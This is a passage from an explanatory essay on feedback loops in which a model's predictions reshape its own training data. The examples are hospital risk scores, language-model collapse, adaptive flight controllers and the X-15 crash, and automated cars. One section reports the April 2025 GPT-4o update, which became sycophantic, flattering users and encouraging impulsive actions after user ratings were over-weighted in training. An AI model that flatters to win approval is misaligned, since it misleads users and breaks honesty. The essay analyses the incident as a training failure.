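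Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices but probably produce an unrepresentative group, and the next model would be less accurate for the kinds of people who seldom volunteer. Holding out whole hospitals lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but makes the quality of care depend on where people live. A simple random draw gives the best data, and it works best if patients are not asked for consent. UK hospitals do not necessarily need consent to train a model on patients' records or to use a model in their care. Chislett and colleagues think withholding a score may be different, because it is done to benefit other patients.

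Whether to use a hold-out set should depend on what is at stake. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider hold-out sets easier to accept for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care usually works well, and accept that they cannot be used where even one missing score is intolerable. The case for a hold-out set is also stronger before anyone has shown that the score helps, because a random hold-out set can also test this. In the worked example, the hospital already knows that the treatment cuts the risk by two-thirds, so 20 avoidable complications a year would be hard to justify to a patient who had one of them. The hospital could instead treat the group in the example by a fixed rule and hold out only patients for whom the benefit is uncertain. It could also withhold the score only for a short period before each update.

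### Recording the treatment, or predicting without it

A less drastic remedy is to record who got the treatment and include that in the model as a variable. This fails in the worked example because a treated year has no untreated patients to learn from. When staff treat only some patients, the model has data on both groups, but comparing them can be badly misleading.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, illustrate this with PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, it gives a 15 percent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the entry for medication to "no" lowers the risk to 11 percent. She should certainly not stop taking it. People on the medication have often had high blood pressure for years, which raises their risk and which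 the model does not include. Training only on people who do not take the medication would give about the same 11 percent, for the same reason.

Ignoring treatment can be just as dangerous. Researchers had hoped to use a model of pneumonia deaths to decide which patients could safely stay at home, but it gave people with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of the problem. Its developers did not account for people who started taking statins during the study, so it may give low scores to some people who would be at higher risk without the drugs.

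Van Geloven and colleagues recommend predicting two risks for each patient, one with the treatment and one without. In the worked example, these would stay at 10 and 30 percent however many patients staff treated, and the alternation would stop. But estimating them from ordinary records requires data on when each treatment started and stopped, and on everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. If doctors reacted to something nobody wrote down, the estimates can be wrong. Randomized trials avoid this problem, but they are often small and exclude many of the patients a hospital sees.

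Chislett and colleagues doubt that most British hospitals record enough for this approach, and it is often impossible to tell how much a score influenced a decision. A hospital with good records could use the approach for most patients and check the results on a small hold-out set, so fewer patients would go without the score.

Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the old score and using the new one alongside it. In the worked example, staff would continue to treat because of the old score of 30 percent, and the new score of 10 percent would correctly describe the risk that remains after treatment. No patient loses a useful score, but the hospital has to keep every old model running, and treatments can accumulate. In simulations, the scores settled under some assumptions and behaved chaotically under others.

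### What recent hospital data can show

Ordinary retraining works well when the model did not cause the change in its data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) used emergency-department records from 2018 to 2023 to test a model that predicts which patients will need a hospital bed. The original model, trained on records from 2016 and 2017, had an average AUC of 0.875 and did worst between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better. These results do not conflict with the losses that Vaid and colleagues found, because the model ran on past records and its predictions could not affect anyone's care.

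Evidence is mixed on whether risk scores get worse over time. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites a study that followed four models over two and a half years and 1.83 million records and found a gradual decline in performance, which it attributed to changes in the patients. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) concludes that decline is not inevitable. It cites studies in which suicide-risk models stayed stable, and one by Walsh and colleagues in which the predicted risks became inaccurate during real use but a simple recalibration corrected them.

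That correction shows why accuracy figures from a deployed score are hard to interpret. Lowering the predicted risks is right if fewer people now attempt suicide for reasons unrelated to the score. But if the predictions are too high because the score prompted care that prevented attempts, lowering them could take that care away from the people it protects. Telling the two cases apart would require comparing the scored patients with similar people whose care the score did not influence.

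### How the FDA handles models that change

Regulators have to decide whether to approve an updated model even when the evidence is this ambiguous. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer seek permission for changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software* (Vecchione), a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes it covers without a new application for each, though other changes may still need one, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The agency published its first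 final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

Whether a plan prevents the treatment loop depends on the test it requires. Suppose the plan for the score in the worked example allows yearly retraining as long as the new model fits the latest records at least as well as the old one. After a year of successful treatment, the new model predicts a risk of 10 percent, while the old one still predicts 30. The new model fits the records perfectly, so the manufacturer can release it without further review, and staff then stop the treatment. If the plan required a test on hold-out patients, whose risk is still 30 percent, the new model would fail.

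Liley and colleagues criticized the FDA's first proposal, from 2019, because it allowed updates without dealing with this bias. Van Amsterdam and colleagues made a related objection to the agency's 2023 principles for change control plans, which they saw as centered on monitoring predictive performance. A plan could meet both objections within the same framework by requiring manufacturers to track treatments and patient outcomes as well as accuracy.

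The European Union is stricter and treats each updated score as a new product that needs its own approval. This gives regulators more chances to catch a bad update, but only if they ask for the right evidence. A second review would also pass the 10 percent score if it again compared the model with the latest records.

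## Language models trained on model-written text and user ratings

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the public web, and then adjust its answers using people's ratings. Both kinds of data now depend partly on earlier models, because people publish model-written text and users rate a deployed model's answers. A developer who downloads a billion web pages usually can't tell which of them a model wrote.

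### Why repeated fitting loses variety

Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that training indiscriminately on model-written text causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original data (its rare cases) disappear. They called this model collapse and showed it in language models and two simpler kinds of model. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues reported similar damage in image generators. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, credit these two groups with the first evidence that output degrades badly when each model trains only on the output of the one before it.

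Repeatedly fitting a bell curve shows how the variety is lost. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with a certain variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Draw 100 heights at random, fit a new curve to them, draw the next 100 from the fitted curve, and continue. Any 100 heights lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted curve is on average a little too narrow:

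expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance,

where n is the number of samples. With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1 percent each round, and after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent of the original. The curve's center also wanders, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over the 100 rounds.

Statisticians usually correct the narrowness by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. This doesn't solve the problem, because the random changes multiply, so a 10 percent fall followed by a 10 percent rise leaves 99 percent of the original variance. After 100 corrected rounds, half of all runs would still have less than about 36 percent of the original variance, while a few runs with very large variance would raise the average. Without the correction, half would have less than about 13 percent.

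Hardt points out that a language model retrained only on its own output would not change if it had unlimited data and fit that data perfectly. Every model would then be performatively stable, just as every split of patrols is stable in the urn model when crime rates are equal. Collapse therefore comes from finite samples and, as *RAG Collapse* (2026) adds, from models that fit their training data imperfectly.

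Developers train on trillions of words, so sampling error hardly affects common expressions, but it can eliminate rare ones. *RAG Collapse* gives the example of someone who rolls a die ten times, never rolls a 2, and reweights the die to match the results. The new die can never roll a 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face 73 percent of the time. A fact that would appear once on average in a generated dataset has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all, and if it is missing, a model trained only on that dataset cannot recover it.

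### Keeping real text in the mix

Training each model only on the previous model's output is more extreme than ordinary practice, because older human writing remains available. Bertrand and colleagues (2024) gave conditions under which retraining on a mixture of real and generated data keeps a model close to the real distribution. They also tested this on image generators, according to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026). Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers can stabilize training by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data.

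The same remedies work for the bell curve. The table gives the expected variance after very many rounds, as a share of the original.

| Data for each new fit | Long-run expected variance |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last fit | 0% |
| 99 samples from the last fit, 1 new real one | 66% |
| 90 samples from the last fit, 10 new real ones | 95% |
| The 100 original heights and all later samples, with 100 more from the last fit each round | 98% |

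In the last row, real heights make up only about 1 percent of the data after 100 rounds, yet the variance barely falls. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the one before, so its errors matter less.

Hardt's version applies to language models directly. Suppose a share p of each round's data is real and the current model wrote the rest. With unlimited data, the next model's probability for each possible next word is

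p × (probability in real text) + (1 − p) × (current model's probability).

Each round therefore multiplies the model's distance from real text by 1 − p, so (1 − p)ᵗ of the original distance remains after t rounds. With p = 10 percent, about 12 percent remains after 20 rounds. Real text is the stable signal here, as video quality was in the watch-time example.

The starting model's influence can disappear even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. The influence disappears if the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains permanently if the share is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

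Keeping all the old data protects variety, but by Hardt's formula it also makes the first model's mistakes last longer. Suppose each round adds one part real text and nine parts generated text to a pool that started at the size of one round's addition. After 20 rounds, about 77 percent of the first model's influence remains, compared with 12 percent if the developer discards the old data each round.

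Hardt's calculation leaves out sampling error, which may explain why some experiments look less reassuring. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained language models from scratch in such a loop and found that fresh data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. In the bell-curve example with 10 real samples per round, the variance also falls at first, then settles at 95 percent. A short experiment could not easily distinguish a decline like this from one that continues to zero.

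*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more pessimistic theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. But a model can stop improving without getting worse. Suppose 0.1 percent of the heights come from a generator whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation. This biases the estimated mean by a thousandth of a standard deviation, however large the dataset is. Chance errors are larger than this bias until the dataset reaches about a million heights. Language-model developers do use datasets that large, so the limit could make their models somewhat less accurate, but it does not mean the models would degenerate. *Context Collapse* also reports an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the disagreement looks larger than it is because researchers use the term "model collapse" for several different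 failures.

A model can train entirely on generated text without collapsing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. Whether a model collapses over many rounds depends on whether errors from an unstable source can reach it, directly or through other models. A small model that learns only from a larger one does not collapse if the larger model's sources are stable.

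### Has today's web damaged newer models?

Applying these results to the web requires an estimate of how much of it models have written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and estimate that 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. This share grew 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and 8.1 points a year after that. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a lower figure, 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. The figure is over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

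Both studies used the detector Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector for English pages, corrected for the detectors' errors, and left out very short pages. These differences probably explain much of the gap, but neither figure is precise enough to rely on heavily.

In Hardt's formula, a generated share of 24 percent is nearly harmless, since only 1.4 percent of the starting model's influence would remain after three rounds. The formula assumes that the other 76 percent comes from a fixed, reliable source, which is optimistic for the web. But developers do not have to use pages in the proportions they find them. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages from the least-connected sites but only 11.6 percent of pages from the most central ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. A filter that caught four-fifths of the AI-written pages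 would reduce their share from 24 to about 6 percent. It would also discard some human writing, because detectors sometimes mistake it for AI text. The detector Pew used flagged about 1 percent of .com pages in samples from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

There is much less evidence about the models trained on this text. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI in the creative industries, describes the published evidence of collapse in recent releases as "mixed". *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, trained fairly small models with combinations of the training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. It attributes most of the progress to the data. The newer datasets should not have helped this much if model-written text had badly damaged them. But their builders had also become better at selecting and cleaning text,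 which could hide some damage.

Changes in web text also have other causes. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that web training data were drifting well before 2022, partly because the collections covered different sites over time. Model-written text cannot explain that earlier drift, though it may have accelerated the recent changes. To isolate its effect, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on the 2026 web and one on the same web with its AI-written pages replaced by human ones. No work described here does this at the scale of a leading model, so the safest conclusion is that the web has not caused an obvious collapse, but a gradual loss of rare knowledge remains possible.

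### When people choose which answers to keep

People's choices can also remove variety systematically, whereas the bell curve loses it by chance. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if people select which outputs go into the next training set, repeated retraining moves the model toward what those people prefer.

Suppose a model gives flattering answers half the time and blunt ones half the time. Users see two answers to each question. When one is flattering and the other blunt, they choose the flattering one 60 percent of the time. If x is the current share of flattering answers and the next model trains only on the chosen answers, its share will be

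x² + 0.6 × 2x(1 − x).

The first term covers pairs in which both answers are flattering, and the second covers pairs in which only one is. The share of flattering answers rises from 50 percent to 55, 60 and 65 percent over the first three rounds, reaches 89 percent after ten, and continues towards 100 percent. Users had only a mild preference for flattery and chose the blunt answer in two out of five mixed pairs, but the final model almost never gives a blunt answer.

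If a tenth of each training set comes from the original, evenly divided answers, the share of flattering answers settles at 79 percent. The same proportion of real data kept the bell curve's variance at 95 percent of its original value. Real data helps less here because users' choices push every round in the same direction, whereas chance errors partly cancel.

The example assumes that users' preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and studies a loop in which the model's outputs also change what people prefer. It also cites work on models that train on one another's output, where the effect of people's selections can grow, shrink or reverse. A company that collects careful ratings could therefore get a worse model if its training data include output from a competitor's model.

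### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of training on user ratings going wrong involves GPT-4o, then a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. An April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI described the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects that changes to how the model used memory and recent data contributed.

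Changing the weight on user ratings can change which answer training favors. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 for quality and gets a thumbs-up from 60 percent of users, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 for quality and gets a thumbs-up from 80 percent. With a weight of 0.4 on ratings and 0.6 on quality, the candid answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.80. If the weights are swapped, its score falls to 0.76 and training favors the flattering answer, even though users rate both answers as they did before.

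A fixed collection of old ratings, given too much weight, would have produced the same error without any feedback loop. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account mentions training on ratings of the sycophantic version, which OpenAI withdrew within days. The training problem was therefore mostly a badly weighted signal.

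The decision to release the update came closer to a loop. OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the user trial, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning approval. If a company repeatedly chose versions this way, it would create the kind of outer loop that can reward steering, even if it never trained on ratings.

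A model could also affect its own ratings by changing who uses it. In the example with a weight of 0.4, suppose a slightly flattering model drives away some people who want candid answers. If approval of candid answers among the remaining users falls from 60 to 45 percent, the score for those answers drops to 0.78. The flattering answer now scores higher, even though the developer has not changed the weights. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts shows that this happened, and four days would have been very little time for such a shift.

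OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which should help if people eventually tire of flattery. But a model that scores well on long-term satisfaction may have changed what satisfies people, as the long-term recommender did with its simulated users.

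### Simulating a changing audience

Researchers outside these companies cannot easily observe how a chatbot's audience responds to retraining. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this response in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. They divided prompts between an advantaged group, which the model supposedly serves better, and a disadvantaged group. A language model answered the prompts, and the next version trained on its answers. Each round included fewer prompts from the disadvantaged group, as if its members were gradually giving up on the model. The researchers set this decline in advance, so it did not depend on how well the model served either group.

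Over repeated training, the model increasingly favored the advantaged group's viewpoint or style (preference bias), but the difference in its accuracy between the groups (disparate bias) shrank.

One test of preference bias used news articles, with right-leaning articles as the advantaged group. Left-leaning articles' share of the training prompts fell from 40 to 22 percent over three rounds. The model continued 1,000 articles, half from each side, and a separate program classified the political leaning of each continuation. The table gives the percentage of continuations classified as right-leaning for Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A neutral model would score about 50.

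| Training method | Text in the training data | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training the last model | Human | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| Continue training the last model | Model-written | 55.9 | 71.4 |
| Start again from the base model | Human | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Start again from the base model | Model-written | 55.9 | 64.9 |

Training on human text with the same changing mix of articles raised the score by 4 to 5 points. The model's own text added nearly 12 points more when each version continued from the last and inherited its bias, but only 4 more when each version started from the base model. The model-written text also made the continuations less coherent, and the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

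Another comparison casts doubt on how much the simulated audience contributed. With an older model, Llama 2, the score rose from 58.0 to 74.0 when the disadvantaged group shrank, and to 74.6 when the mix of users stayed fixed and only the prompts were new. In this test, user feedback added nothing to the bias from self-training. The feedback had a clearer effect in the test of creative and factual writing, where the model's preference for the advantaged factual style grew faster when the audience changed.

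Preventing collapse does not necessarily prevent this bias. In *Bias Amplification*, Ze Wang, Zekun Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a right-leaning bias continued to grow even when they reduced model collapse. Different sets of neurons appeared to cause the two problems. In the 2026 study, keeping all the earlier data also slowed but did not stop the rise in political bias.

Wang, Cai and colleagues found that disparate bias fell, but so did overall accuracy. Disparate bias here is the gap in accuracy between easy mathematics problems, treated as the advantaged group, and hard ones. The gap can shrink even when accuracy falls on both groups. For example, if accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent on easy problems and from 40 to 30 percent on hard ones, the gap shrinks from 40 to 30 points. The changing audience made accuracy fall faster with the larger of two mathematics models and more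 slowly with the smaller one.

To counter preference bias, the researchers generated several answers to each prompt, selected those that scored well for fluency and similarity to the original human text, and took more from the disadvantaged group. This worked better than any other method they tried on the news articles. The method needs human text for comparison, which a company might not have for its users' questions.

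Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate its own answers, whereas ratings teach it to prefer some answers over others. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An automatic fluency detector chose the better answer in each pair. Preference bias fell slightly, from 63.1 to 61.3 percent, when each version continued from the last, and the writing became more coherent. The result shows that training on comparisons need not increase political bias, but the people who rated ChatGPT's answers apparently favored flattery, which a fluency detector does not reward.

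## Adaptive controllers: learning from data the controller produced

A developer may take months to retrain a language model on text that earlier models influenced. An adaptive controller can do something similar many times a second while flying an aircraft. A controller measures the output of the machine or process it controls, called the plant, and uses the measurement to choose the next input. This arrangement is called feedback. The gain is how strongly the input responds to an error in the output. For example, an autopilot with a gain of 2 moves a control surface by 2 degrees for each degree that the nose is off target. Engineers usually fix the gains in advance, but an adaptive controller changes its gains using data from its own operation.

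In the simplest case, the output y is the plant's deviation from its target, the input is u, and

y_next = a·y + b·u.

The number a is how much of the deviation carries over to the next step if the controller does nothing, and b is how strongly the input acts. A controller with gain k sets u = −k·y, which gives

y_next = (a − bk)·y.

The term in brackets is the loop factor. If it lies between −1 and 1, deviations shrink toward zero and the plant is stable. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, deviations grow by 20 percent per step without a controller. A gain of 0.9 makes the loop factor 0.3, so a deviation of 10 shrinks to 3, then 0.9.

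A standard stability proof assumes that a and b are fixed, or at least stay within known limits. If a is 1.2 and b is between 0.8 and 1.2, a gain k of 1.2 keeps the loop factor between −0.24 and 0.24. The proof also assumes that disturbances, such as gusts of wind, do not depend on the controller's design. If the plant starts at its target and gusts move it by at most 1 unit per step, it then stays within 1/(1 − 0.24), or about 1.3 units, of the target. But this calculation requires a fixed k. In an adaptive controller, k depends on past data, which include past gusts, so a gust can affect whether the plant is stable.

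### How accurate data can lead to a bad gain

Suppose a controller with a gain of 0.9 tries to estimate a and b from its own records. The input always equals −0.9y, so the records show only that each deviation is 0.3 times the last. Any pair with a − 0.9b = 0.3 fits them, including the true values, a = 1.2 and b = 1, and false ones such as a = 0.48 and b = 0.2. More data of the same kind would not help, even if random gusts moved the plant, because the input would still be exactly −0.9y.

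The controller now uses the false pair to choose a gain that should return the plant to its target in one step. This requires a loop factor of zero, so it sets k = a/b = 0.48/0.2 = 2.4. The true loop factor is then 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, so a deviation of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and keeps growing. The false model fitted every past observation perfectly, but acting on it made a stable loop unstable. The controller's data contained nothing about actions it had not taken, a gap similar to the one in police records for areas without patrols.

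The remedy is to vary the input deliberately. If the controller adds a test signal v, so that u = −0.9y + v, then

y_next = 0.3y + bv.

A test signal of 0.1 moves the next output by 0.1 if b is 1, but by only 0.02 if b is 0.2. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it keeps varying enough that all the plant's unknown parameters can be estimated from the data.

Test signals make the system less safe, because each one pushes the plant away from its target. Suppose random gusts typically move the output by 0.5 per step, and the test signals are typically 0.1 in size. After n steps, the estimate of b is typically off by 0.5/(0.1√n), which is 0.5 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 2,500. Doubling the test signals cuts the time needed to a quarter, but in flight it also shakes the aircraft twice as hard. The tests are most useful when engineers know little about the plant, but that is also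 when the effects of the tests are hardest to predict.

### Bursting and slow drift

An adaptive controller whose input varies too little can work well for a long time and then suddenly oscillate. Anderson (1985) showed in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* that several widely used estimation methods can produce these bursts of oscillation, which then die down. According to Espana and Praly (1993), Anderson attributed bursting under random disturbances to commands that did not vary enough.

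In the example above, while the plant stays near its target, noise moves the estimates around among the pairs that fit the data. If they reach a = 0.48 and b = 0.2, the controller raises its gain to 2.4 and the plant starts to swing. The swings provide data at a second gain, which give a − 2.4b = −1.2. Combined with the earlier result, a − 0.9b = 0.3, this gives a = 1.2 and b = 1. A controller that still has its old data can therefore correct the gain, and the plant settles. If it later discards those data to keep up with changes in the plant, its estimates can start to wander again.

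In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) found more serious problems. Stability proofs at the time assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between an input and its effect. Real plants always have some fast behavior that the model omits, such as the bending of a wing. At certain frequencies, the extra lag from this behavior delays a correction by half a cycle, so it reinforces the error it should cancel.

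Rohrs and colleagues also showed that a small, steady disturbance at any frequency, such as the hum from electric power lines, can cause instability. In the simplest algorithm they studied,

rate of change of gain = measured signal × error.

The hum enters both the signal and the error. If it adds 0.1·sin(ωt) to each, their product averages 0.005, because the square of a sine wave averages one half. The gain therefore rises by 0.005 per second, or by 1 every 200 seconds, even though the hum averages zero. Halving the hum makes this drift four times slower but does not stop it. In one simulation, the output seemed to settle for several minutes while a gain drifted until the controller became unstable. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that this slow instability does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

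Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence, which was fair for those algorithms but not for adaptive control in general. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) found that persistent excitation plays a major role in such failures and proposed ways to prevent them. A controller can also ignore errors too small to distinguish from disturbances, or keep its gains within set limits. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, used such limits to prove robustness to behavior omitted from the model, though only for linear plants whose internal state the controller can measure. A history by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) describes adaptive control as widely used in industry.

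### The X-15 accident of November 1967

On November 15, 1967, an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive flight control system broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. NASA and the US Air Force used the X-15 for research at extreme speeds and altitudes. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only one that killed the crew of an aircraft or spacecraft with an adaptive flight control system.

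Control surfaces have less effect in thin air, so the gain has to rise with altitude. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. In the simple model with a = 1.2, this keeps the loop factor close to −1, so the gain would be about 2.2 when b is 1 and 4.4 when thinner air reduces b to 0.5. The system did not need to estimate b, because its own small oscillation served as a test signal.

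The system had only two lasting failures in 65 flights. One pilot judged the aircraft vastly superior to the X-15s with fixed gains, both above the atmosphere and during re-entry. But Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the gain was often wrong. Electrical noise, turbulence or the pilot's movements could resemble the oscillation, which made the system reduce the gain too far. Large, slow signals could overload the electronics and hide the oscillation, which made the gain rise too far. As with the credit models, the system could not distinguish what came from its own operation (endogenous oscillation) from what came from outside (exogenous noise). Both errors occurred on Adams's last flight.

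*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reports that one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the wing began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. According to NASA (2015), nobody had rigorously checked whether this commercial motor could work safely at high altitude.

The noise repeatedly drove the gain down. Above the atmosphere, the X-15 steered with small rockets, which the adaptive system switched on when the average gain reached 90 percent and off when it fell to 60 percent. The low gain kept the automatic rockets off for most of that part of the flight, and no cockpit indicator showed this. Adams eventually switched to separate manual controls, but apparently misread an instrument that had two display modes and turned the aircraft further from its heading. It was flying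 sideways when it entered a spin at about 230,000 feet.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, high enough that Adams still had a good chance of landing, according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*. But large commands and rapid rotation had hidden the oscillation during the spin, and the gain had risen to its maximum. The gain should have fallen as the aircraft dived into thicker air, but the control surfaces began to swing back and forth at their maximum speed, 26 degrees per second. These self-sustaining swings kept the system from lowering the gain. The aircraft broke up less than five minutes after launch.

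The accident board attributed the heading error to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and it attributed the breakup to the adaptive system. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on management, which had not required tests of the experiment, and on ground controllers, who continued the mission despite clear signs of malfunction. They also conclude that Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had disengaged the adaptive system when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

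Thompson and Welsh write that the system "functioned as designed" but that its designers had not considered this combination of conditions. They hold it partly responsible, which seems right. The adaptive system broke up an aircraft that had recovered from its spin, but an electrical fault and a series of human errors had put the aircraft in that situation.

For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA chose a more cautious design. A fixed-gain controller does most of the steering, and an adaptive part increases that controller's response when errors are large and reduces it when unwanted oscillation appears. In 2013, NASA tested the design on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 trajectories resembling the rocket's.

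### How close is this to retraining?

In the convergence theorem for retraining, the factor εβ/γ limits how far apart successive models can be. It is more like the factor that multiplies the error in the gain each time the controller redesigns itself than like the loop factor. The loop factor also shows whether an error shrinks from one round to the next, but it describes the plant's deviation while the gain stays fixed.

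Suppose the controller assumes a fixed value B for b. After each redesign, it re-estimates a from the latest data and sets k to that estimate divided by B. Each such update multiplies the error in the gain by 1 − b/B. The table starts from a gain of 0.9, with true values a = 1.2 and b = 1.

| Assumed value B | Next three gains | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4, −3.6, 20.4 | −4 | runs away |
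| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.9, 1.5 | −1 | alternates for ever |
| 0.8 | 1.275, 1.181, 1.205 | −0.25 | settles at 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.05, 1.125, 1.163 | 0.5 | settles at 1.2 |

The second row shows why the two factors need separate checks. The plant is stable at both gains, with loop factors of 0.3 and −0.3, but the redesign never settles.

If the gain settles, it settles at 1.2, the best value, even though the assumed b is wrong. Retraining is not guaranteed to settle on the best model, and in some of the credit examples it settled on the worst one available. The controller does better here because it can measure directly whether it has reached its goal. At a gain of 1.2, the deviation disappears in one step.

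The more basic problem with the comparison is that people can respond to the prediction itself. An aircraft obeys fixed physical laws, so it responds the same way to a given movement of its control surfaces, whatever the controller predicted. The values of a and b change with altitude and speed, but not because the controller has estimated them, so engineers can measure them in test flights and use the results later under the same conditions. A bank that experiments with its scores to measure how borrowers respond, however, may change that response.

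## Automated vehicles: hazard analysis when road users adapt

People around an automated car can learn how it behaves and adapt to it, as borrowers adapt to a bank. A pedestrian who has seen these cars stop for everyone may step in front of one more readily than in front of a car driven by a human. The automated car's safety record then depends partly on what people expect it to do.

Engineers estimate how safe a car is with a hazard analysis, a procedure that lists how a system could cause harm and estimates or limits how often it will. For each dangerous situation, they multiply how often the situation occurs by the chance that it ends in harm, then add up the results:

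collisions per km = Σ λₛpₛ,

where λₛ is how often situation s occurs per kilometer and pₛ is the chance of a collision when it does. New software changes pₛ, which engineers can measure on a test track. They often take λₛ from traffic records or test drives and hold it fixed, which treats the environment as exogenous. But if road users respond to the software, λ and p both depend on its parameters θ. When a company replaces θ with θ′, the collision rate for one situation changes by

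λ(θ)[p(θ′) − p(θ)] + [λ(θ′) − λ(θ)]p(θ′).

An analyst who holds λ fixed calculates only the part before the plus sign. The part after it is the effect of people's response.

### The same car with four times the collisions

Suppose pedestrians step out in front of a car 10 times per 1,000 km, and the car fails to stop once in 100,000 such events. That is one step-out every 100 km and one collision every 10 million km. People then learn that the car practically always yields, and they step out 40 times per 1,000 km. There is now one collision every 2.5 million km, although nobody has changed the car. Each crossing is as safe as before, but there are four times as many. (If people also start to step out at shorter distances, the unchanged car will fail more often per crossing as well.)

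The company now retrains the car, and the result depends on what the company tries to improve. It might use the additional records of people stepping out to improve the braking, which could encourage people to step out even more. Or it might decide that its cars spend too much time waiting and make them more assertive.

| Stage | Step-outs per 1,000 km | Car fails to stop once in | Kilometers per collision |
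|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| People learn that the car yields | 40 | 100,000 | 2.5 million |
| Better braking, before people respond | 40 | 200,000 | 5 million |
| Better braking, after people respond | 60 | 200,000 | 3.3 million |
| More assertive car, before people respond | 40 | 50,000 | 1.25 million |
| More assertive car, after people respond | 10 | 50,000 | 5 million |

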